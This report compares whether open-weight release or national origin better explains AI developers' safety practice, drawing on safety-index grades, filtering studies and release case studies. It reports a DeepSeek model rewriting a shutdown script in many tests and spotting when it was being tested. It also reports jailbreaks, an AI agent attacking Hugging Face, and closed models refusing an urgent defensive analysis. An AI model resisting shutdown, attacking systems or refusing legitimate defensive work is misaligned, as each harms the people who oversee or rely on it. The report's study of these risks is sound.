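# Open-weight or closed, Chinese or Western: which better predicts an AI developer's safety practice

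## What is being compared, and how could the two explanations be told apart?

A trained large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access. This choice largely follows national lines. OpenAI and Anthropic, in the United States, keep the weights of their strongest models private, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, in China, publish theirs. So when the two groups differ in how they guard against misuse or test for danger, the difference could come from the form of release or from the country. The cause matters for policy because a rule about publishing weights would do little to close a gap that comes from national law or business custom.

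### Open-weight and closed models

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to a model, from secret to wholly public. Four count as closed because the weights stay with the developer: models that nobody outside the company can use, models that people can reach only through an app, models that programmers can query through an API (an interface for other software), and models that customers can also fine-tune, or train further on their own examples. At the other three levels, the public can download the weights. These levels differ in whether the training data and code are also released and under what restrictions.

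An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and code are public. "Open source" is a stricter term. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to using it loosely because most "open" releases leave out the data and code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, sorts licences by their requirements. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything. Moonshot and Meta require a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to their models, and Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a threshold of $10 billion. These terms do not prevent anyone from downloading a model, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. A model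 with a strict licence therefore still counts as open-weight here.

### The three parts of safety practice

"Safety practice" covers several activities that need not go together.

A safeguard is a measure that makes a model less likely to cause harm or to help someone cause it. Service-level safeguards, such as content filters and account bans, run on the provider's servers, so they do not apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Developers build weight-level safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests or by removing hazardous material from its training data.

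A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer decides separately what to do with the results.

A safety framework is a published policy that states which severe risks a developer tests for, what results trigger action, and who decides. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

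Release strategy affects safeguards, evaluations and frameworks differently. Publishing the weights limits safeguards, since a developer cannot filter requests to a copy that runs on someone else's computer. It does not limit evaluations or frameworks in this way. A company can test a model for help with bioweapons just as easily before publishing the weights as before opening an API. Bengio and colleagues argue that open-weight models need additional tests, because others can strip out the protections and nobody can recall the weights. If open developers evaluate less, the cause must be something like money, habit or incentive. A single verdict on "safety practice" could therefore hide differences among the three.

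### Who releases what

The table describes fifteen developers as of the start of December 2026, except where it shows an earlier date. "Mixed" means a company publishes the weights of some important models and withholds others.

| Developer | Country | What it releases | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Main GPT models by API only; gpt-oss weights since August 2025 | Mixed, flagship closed |
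| Anthropic | United States | Claude by API only | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | United States (British-based, owned by Google) | Gemini closed; Gemma 4 weights public | Mixed, flagship closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder closed; Muse Spark Open weights since October 2026 | Mixed, flagship closed |
| xAI | United States | Top model closed (December 2025); weights of the older Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 public | Mixed, flagship closed |
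| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron weights, with much of the training data | Open |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 weights (December 2025) | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek weights under the MIT licence | Open |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 weights since August 2026 | Open |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights since November 2026 | Open |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M3 weights, with limits on use | Open |
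| Tencent | China | Open-weight models (December 2025) | Open |
| Baidu | China | Weights of some flagships since June 2025 (December 2025) | Mixed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max weights since August 2026; Qwen4-Max closed | Mixed, newest flagship closed |
| ByteDance | China | Flagship Doubao models closed; some open weights (2025) | Mixed, flagship closed |

Lambert's lecture covers most of the open releases. The evidence for xAI, Mistral, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance is a year old and comes from *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), so any of the five may have changed its approach to releasing weights since then. xAI counts as mixed because it published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5, a former flagship, in August 2025. ByteDance is the hardest to classify. *Beyond DeepSeek* lists it among the Chinese companies that pursue open models, but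 in 2025 it ran its flagship Doubao models only on its own servers.

Two entries changed within the last two months. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, a first for its Max line according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). In November it withheld the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max, but promised to open the smaller Qwen4 models. In July, *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”*, an essay in Chinese by 孙 (2026), had described an American strategy of keeping flagships closed for revenue and central control of safety while releasing open models to win developers. With Qwen4, a Chinese developer is also pairing a closed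 flagship with open models.

### What each explanation predicts

If release strategy is the better predictor, Mistral's safety practice should resemble DeepSeek's because both publish their weights, even though Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese. ByteDance's should resemble OpenAI's, since both run their flagship models on their own servers and can monitor how customers use them. A company that releases both open-weight and closed models should take different precautions for each, and Alibaba's precautions should have changed when it stopped publishing its flagship's weights.

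If country matters more, developers in the same country should have similar safety practices, whether their models are open-weight or closed. ByteDance should resemble DeepSeek, with which it shares regulators, a labour market and a domestic audience. OpenAI should test gpt-oss for the same dangers as its closed GPT models, and Nvidia's safety framework should look more like Anthropic's than like Moonshot's. Mistral is a poor test of this explanation because "Western" is a loose category and a French company answers to European law.

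It is also possible that neither matters much. Anthropic and xAI are both American and both keep their strongest models closed. If they turn out to be as far apart as Anthropic and DeepSeek, then labels of either sort say little about a given company. Leadership, size or distance from the technical frontier might say more. Statisticians measure how much a label tells with the share of variance explained:

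share explained = Σ nₖ(mₖ − m)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − m)²

xᵢ is one developer's score, m the average of all the scores, mₖ the average within group k, and nₖ the number of developers in that group. The result is 0 when every group has the same average and 1 when all the developers within each group have the same score. Small samples inflate it. Even a random split of n developers into two groups explains 1/(n − 1) of the variance on average, which is about 7% for fifteen developers and 14% for eight. A label should be taken seriously only if it explains more than that.

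### Why the obvious comparison fails

When the fifteen developers are sorted by country and by whether their strongest model is open-weight, most fall into two groups. Five are American and closed (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Six are Chinese and open, if Baidu and Tencent are counted as open based on their 2025 releases. Only Nvidia is American and open, and only ByteDance and Alibaba are Chinese and closed, Alibaba for less than three weeks. Mistral is French, so it fits none of these groups.

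The same imbalance appears in usage and performance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 top-scoring open models on a popular leaderboard were Chinese. Comparing open models with closed ones therefore means comparing mostly Chinese models with mostly American ones.

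This is confounding, meaning that two possible causes occur together, so the data cannot show which one matters. Let an American closed developer score b on average, let open release add r to the score, and let being Chinese add c, where either r or c may be negative. A Chinese open developer then scores b + r + c, so the gap between the two groups is r + c. Suppose the American closed group averages 3 on some scale and the Chinese open group averages 1. Then we know only that r + c = −2. Openness might account for the whole gap, or the country might, or each might account for half. Or r could be −3 and c could be +1, in which case Chinese developers would be more careful than American ones with the same form of release. Adding more companies to the same two groups would give a more precise estimate of r + c but would not separate r from c.

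The cells with few companies can divide the gap between openness and country. An American open developer scores b + r, so a score of 1 would mean that openness explains the whole gap, and a score of 3 would mean that it explains none. A Chinese closed developer's score gives c in the same way. But this assumes that the two effects are additive, and they may not be. Open release could make a company careless where the law has no requirements and change nothing where the law is strict. With only one or two companies in a cell, the estimate also includes the effects of anything else particular to them. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, which may affect its safety practice.

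Countries may also influence release strategy itself, a complication that better sampling would not remove. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that Chinese government support played a substantial part in the growth of open models there, though it was not the only cause. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech. Webster also notes that observers have expected Beijing to force a more closed system ever since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. If Beijing did this, and safeguards improved because companies now controlled access, the immediate cause would be a change in release strategy that the state had brought about. A comparison that held release strategy fixed would miss this part of the state's influence and could measure only the influence the country has by other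 routes.

### Comparisons that hold one factor fixed

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing open and closed models from the same company. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba each have both, so the form of release changes while the country, management and most of the staff stay the same. However, the open model is usually less capable, and a company might reasonably take fewer precautions with a weaker model. Alibaba comes closest to avoiding this problem because it released the weights of one flagship model and kept the next one closed, although the second came a few months later and had a new design.

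Comparing open developers across countries holds the form of release fixed and lets the country vary. Mistral, Nvidia and Meta's open line can be compared with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The two groups have recently become more closely matched in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on an index of overall progress and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, at 323. The two companies published those weights within four weeks of each other. As of December 3, the best closed models had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier, which puts the American leader about three months behind the Chinese one. That is close enough for the two models to raise similar questions about danger.

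Within China, ByteDance's Doubao or Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which are closed, can be compared with the open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. This holds national law constant, but it is the weakest of the comparisons because ByteDance and Alibaba both publish the weights of other models they make. Baidu can instead be compared with itself before and after June 2025, when it released the weights of Ernie 4.5. Until then, its chief executive was among the strongest Chinese advocates of proprietary models.

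### What a company does and what it publishes

All of these comparisons need a measure of safety practice, but most available measures only measure what developers publish. Graders read frameworks, model cards (the summaries developers issue with a model) and test reports, and give credit for what they find. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing therefore gets the same score as one that never tests.

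Meta's releases show that the safety testing a developer does can differ greatly from the testing it publishes. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit it to publish one. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had made such an assessment privately. Meta disclosed more about Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the framework's thresholds for release, and refers readers to a model card for detailed results. The full evaluation report was to follow. A grader who counted only full reports published on release day would have scored Meta at zero for an evaluation that it says it carried out.

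A company can also look more careful than it is, because it can describe measures that outsiders cannot check. Alibaba says that it removed data meant to boost attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Without the weights, outsiders can test the model's answers through Alibaba's service, but they cannot easily tell how much of the caution comes from the model and how much from a filter in front of it. Open weights make that check easier, because anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and see what it refuses, regardless of what Moonshot has written about it. Outsiders can therefore observe open developers' safeguards fairly directly. For evaluations and frameworks, however, they depend on what the company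 publishes, in China and America alike, so a country where companies publish less will look less careful than it is.

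## Which safeguards survive the release of a model's weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the download does not include the safeguards that run in the developer's own service, and anyone who has a copy can weaken the safeguards built into the weights. Release strategy can therefore directly shape safety practice, whether the developer is Chinese or Western.

Releasing a model's weights could lead a company to work less on filters and more on testing. The company may see little point in building protections that others can remove, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that private developers have limited incentives to build robust ones for open-weight models. But the company also has more reason to look for mistakes before release, because it cannot correct them afterward.

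### What stays on the provider's servers

A company that offers a model as a service can use one filter to catch dangerous requests before they reach the model and another to catch dangerous answers before they reach the user. These filters, often smaller AI models, are separate from the main model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can therefore run the model without the filters, even if the developer publishes them too.

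Account checks and bans don't survive the release of a model's weights, because they depend on the provider knowing who is asking, and a downloaded copy runs without an account. On its own service, a provider can demand identification before it allows sensitive work, and it can ban a customer who keeps asking for help with malware.

Monitoring fails for a similar reason. AI companies know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological attacks with closed models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says, according to The Decoder. Requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer, so the developer cannot stop such misuse and learns little from it about what the next model's safeguards should cover.

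As a last resort, the provider of a closed model can patch or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say is downloaded over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask download sites to remove the old one, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it.

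Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals on many topics) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block such prompts once they learn of them, but neither this nor any other service-level safeguard would work on a stolen copy of the weights.

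Most open developers also run their own service, where their filters still stop some misuse. If a share h of all harmful requests goes through that service and the filters stop a share f of those, they stop hf of the total. For example, if h is 0.5 and f is 0.9, they stop 45%. But a better filter gives people a reason to go elsewhere, so h tends to fall as f rises. Few people own hardware that can run a model with trillions of parameters, but other companies rent out access to open models and decide for themselves what to filter.

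### One DeepSeek model with and without guardrails

In November 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the model with and without additional guardrails and measured the difference. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, which designed and ran the tests itself. DeepSeek agreed the payment in advance and had no power to change the findings.

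Some tests measured whether the model would interfere with an attempt to shut it down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The guardrails therefore prevented about 70% of the rewriting, but they don't come with the downloaded weights. The 40% rate is for the model as DeepSeek trained it, before anyone has altered it.

The testers also attacked the model's refusals with jailbreaks that they adapted during testing. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With the guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study.

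Neither shutdown figure reliably estimates what the model would do in ordinary use. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised this kind of benchmark as a test, so it may behave differently elsewhere. The gap between the two figures is probably more reliable, because the model and the task were the same in both conditions. The behaviour has also appeared in other tests. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software intended to shut it down.

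The difference matters when outsiders compare developers, because DeepSeek would look considerably better in tests run through its own service than in tests of its published weights.

### Removing hazardous training data

The most promising weight-level safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by screening the training text and dropping documents on, say, how to weaponise viruses. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and developers find it hard to remove later. Filtering leaves less dangerous knowledge to uncover than training the model to refuse, which only hides what the model knows.

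In a 2025 study by O'Brien and others, filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also threw out many harmless documents. In that study and others, filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of later training meant to restore it (a step is one small update to the weights). However, OpenAI's researchers found that one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and that it does less for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity.

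O'Brien's team found that a model trained on data filtered to remove information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. No one had directly tested whether such a model does as well on complex real tasks as an unfiltered one. Human experts search better than novices, so filtering may still help even when the model has access to the web.

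Hacking is a harder case for filtering than biology, because the knowledge that lets a model attack software also lets it find and fix flaws. Moonshot still tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on its Kimi website on October 23, 2026. It had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

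Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which a model had three attempts to exploit each of several recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

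Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. One possible reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so it kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Another is that a model may become better at exploiting software by becoming better at programming, in which case no filter could remove the first skill without weakening the second.

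According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. It never promised a harmless model. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

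Whether that comparison is fair depends on which models count as already available. If a closed model's provider filters requests and bans accounts, criminals cannot use it freely, so an equally capable open model could add considerable risk. Other open models are a better baseline. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it.

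*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a December report from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares how well K3.1 Pro and an Anthropic model from June attack simulated computer networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as the Anthropic model. That supports Moonshot's claim that it trails the most advanced closed models, but it also means that the release made more capable attacks available to anyone who downloads the weights.

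### Training a model to resist alteration

Other methods work after the model has learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" algorithms are meant to erase the knowledge, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make it hard to restore. During training, for example, the developer might simulate attempts to alter the model and reward it for staying safe after them.

So far these methods have worked poorly. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. In attacks by other researchers, standard safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of training steps, and the best methods last several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it is unclear whether any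 achievable resistance would seriously hinder an attacker. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost.

People have altered thousands of the open-weight text models in circulation specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Precautions before and around a release

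A developer can do little once it has published a model's weights, so much depends on what it does beforehand. Guardrail-free testing examines the model with its service-level safeguards switched off, as it would be for anyone who downloads it. The unguarded half of Concordia AI's study is an example. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires such a test before any open-weight release. A more demanding version also tests copies that the testers have deliberately altered, because these may carry out tasks that the original refuses.

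Pre-release tests protect people only if a bad result can delay or stop the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's view that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The provider of a closed model can partly make up for this by watching what happens after launch, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it on the test results alone.

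In a staged release, an open-weight developer first offers the model through its own service, so it can learn from real use and watch for trouble before publishing the weights. Moonshot has done this twice. It ran Kimi K3 as a service before publishing the weights, and in that interval British and American government testers issued the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 23, 2026). When it launched K3.1 Pro, it promised to publish the weights within twelve days.

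The Kimi K3 case shows that a staged release achieves little if nothing can halt it. The government testers judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks if directed to and given initial access, The Decoder reported. According to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from taking part in offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Defenders got some warning, but twelve days, or even a few weeks, is not long to find misuse that people are trying to hide.

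Researchers have also proposed forms of release between open and closed, in which users hold only part of the model, an encrypted copy, or a copy that runs only on approved hardware. None is ready for a leading model. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, roughly a hundred thousand times as many.

Licences are an older tool, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that Moonshot attached a restrictive one to Kimi K3. A licence can influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will not deter a criminal. To enforce it, the developer must find out who is using the model. Statistical tests can sometimes show that one model descends from another, but applying current methods to everything on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, would take millions of comparisons. Many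 watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model or its output) disappear after routine modifications.

Finally, a developer can publish the filter as a separate model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims that it performs as well as models seven times its size. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released similar tools. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could put Shieldstral in front of it and write rules to suit its patients. This would give the hospital its own service-level safeguard, which it could update at any time. The approach works only for operators who want protection, since someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install the filter.

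### What open-weight developers say they use

Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten popular open-weight models to see which of these substitutes developers report. The models were the most downloaded from each of ten organisations that released models between January and October 2025. The most common substitute was safety-focused data curation, which includes filtering hazardous material and, in some cases, choosing data for later safety training.

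| Model | Developer | Country | Account of safety-focused data curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | United States | A dedicated section |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States | A paragraph |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | United States | A paragraph |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | United States | A paragraph |
| Gemma 3 | Google | United States | One to three sentences |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | One to three sentences |
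| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | None |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | None |
| LLaDA-8B | Renmin University | China | None |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG | South Korea | None |

Almost no developers reported any other safeguards. No document mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing a model's later use. Only OpenAI described testing deliberately altered copies of a model, gpt-oss. The documents for several image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes gave even less detail, and only those for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x mentioned safety-focused data curation.

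All ten developers published their weights, so release strategy cannot explain the differences in the table, but country might. All five American developers described some data curation, compared with one of the four Chinese developers. If these six had been picked at random from the nine, they would have included all five American developers only about 5% of the time.

That is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and may have carried over habits from them. Casper and colleagues also stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. The documents are also old. A year later, Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro included a before-and-after measurement of the effect of its data removal, which is more informative than a paragraph about curation.

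### The 2026 dispute over whether open weights can be kept safe

These limits became a subject of public debate in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent a letter to Washington opposing restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

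In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argues against releasing the weights of the most capable models because guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* adds his point that the developer can no longer update the guardrails either. Amodei says this risk is the same whether the weights come from China or anywhere else. He also worries that an authoritarian state could secretly train a powerful model for its army and security services, a risk that depends on the country but not on whether the weights are open.

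Supporters of open weights mostly accept that a developer loses control of a model after releasing its weights. Many see this as an advantage, because no single company can then decide who uses the model or for what. They also object that closed developers such as Anthropic stand to gain if governments become more suspicious of their open competitors. This commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's claims carefully, but it does not show that a released model can be recalled.

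The stronger reply is that open models help defenders and ordinary users protect themselves. Moonshot argues that these models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Users can also add their own filters, as with Shieldstral.

The best evidence for this reply is an incident in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's researchers asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because their restrictions covered requests related to hacking. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI’s role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported that the researchers then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which completed the analysis. Hugging Face fended off the attack.

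Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the much broader lesson that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, told reporters that this was overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Zhang similarly argues that a defender has to guard every way in because an attacker needs only one success. Early polling of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

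Amodei accepts that open models also help defenders, but sees a strong imbalance in biology, where a sufficiently capable model could help turn viruses into weapons quickly. According to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI*, he treats the defenders' supposed advantage as an assumption to be tested. The Hugging Face incident cannot settle whether defenders have the advantage in biology, because software teams can fix a flaw far faster than a country can produce and distribute a vaccine.

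Even for hacking, the incident supports both sides. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse, but it also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests, so an attacker could have had the same help. OpenAI and Anthropic know who their customers are, so they could in principle lift their restrictions only for a company under attack. But their models refused Hugging Face's requests during an actual attack, while Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

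## Do published safety grades divide developers by release strategy or by country?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades leading AI developers on safety. The institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology. In this fourth edition, published in July 2026, the top four places went to American companies whose flagship models are closed. Last place went to Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights. The ranking could support an explanation based on either release strategy or country, depending on how one classifies Mistral and Alibaba.

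### How the index is made

Staff at the institute gather evidence on 37 indicators, each a fairly narrow question, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find safety flaws in its models. Most of the evidence is public: model cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and scores on safety benchmarks. In April 2026 the institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they rarely disclose, including whistleblowing and internal use of new models. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

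The indicators belong to six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, protection against fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how well a published policy identifies, measures, treats and governs severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
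- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosure, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation.

The risk assessment domain corresponds closely to what this report calls evaluation, and the frameworks domain to what it calls safety frameworks. The current harms domain comes closest to grading safeguards, though it also covers lawsuits and defence contracts.

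Seven reviewers then grade the companies from A+ to F, with each reviewer grading the domains that suit their expertise. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. It converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averages the six domains for an overall score. The four indicators on governance therefore count as much as the ten on information sharing. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A gap of 0.01, like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, is best treated as a tie.

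The choice of companies limits what the index can show. The institute picked them mainly by their models' rankings on a popular leaderboard in April 2026 and made sure to include companies from North America, Asia and Europe. Moonshot is missing, as are Nvidia and ByteDance, two of the most useful companies for separating country from release strategy.

### The scores

The table gives the overall scores and the grades in the three domains that matter most here. "Closed" and "open" describe the flagship model that the institute graded, as of June 2026.

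| Company | Country | Graded flagship | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | Open | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
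| Alibaba | China | Closed | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | United States | Closed | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | Open | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Alibaba is known for open models, but it counts as closed here because the institute graded a Qwen Max model, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of any Max model until August. Meta's graded flagship, Muse Spark, was also closed at the time.

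The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one, because one company each from the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade. That is a fair description of the bottom of the table, but it does not show that country is irrelevant, since average grades could still differ by country. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, was more careful when asked about the pattern. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that he wondered whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been at it longest, and that he declined to guess.

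### How much each label explains

The institute does not publish a measure of how well country or release strategy predicts its scores. The figures that follow are new calculations from those scores, using the share of variance explained. For American companies against all others, the steps are:

1. The nine scores average 1.274.
2. Subtracting that average from each score, squaring the differences and adding them up gives a total spread of 5.72.
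3. The five American companies average 1.784 and the other four average 0.638.
4. The spread between the groups is 5 × (1.784 − 1.274)² + 4 × (0.638 − 1.274)² = 1.30 + 1.62 = 2.92.
5. The share explained is 2.92 ÷ 5.72 = 0.51.

So the split between American companies and the rest explains about half the spread in grades. A random split of the nine companies would explain about 13% on average. Of the 126 ways to divide them into groups of five and four, only six explain as much as this one does. Chance alone would rarely produce a division this strong, although the nine companies are not a random sample.

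The same calculation gives different results for other groupings. The table also includes the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, which covered the same companies except Mistral. At the time, Meta's flagship model still had open weights.

| Grouping | July 2026 (nine companies) | December 2025 (eight companies) |
|---|---|---|
| American or not | 0.51 | 0.39 |
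| Western or Chinese | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Closed or open, by graded flagship | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Closed or open, with Alibaba counted as open | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Average for a random split | 0.13 | 0.14 |

If Alibaba counts as open in 2026 because it publishes the weights of most other Qwen models, the closed group is exactly the five American companies. Country and release strategy then divide the companies in the same way, so both score 0.51. Counting Meta as open too, for its older Llama models, lowers release strategy's score to 0.49.

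Nine scores are too few to support fine comparisons between these figures. Removing xAI alone raises the figure for American companies against the rest from 0.51 to 0.77, and the figure for closed against open flagships from 0.40 to 0.57. Both changes are larger than the original gap of 0.11 between the two figures.

### Mistral and Alibaba point in opposite directions

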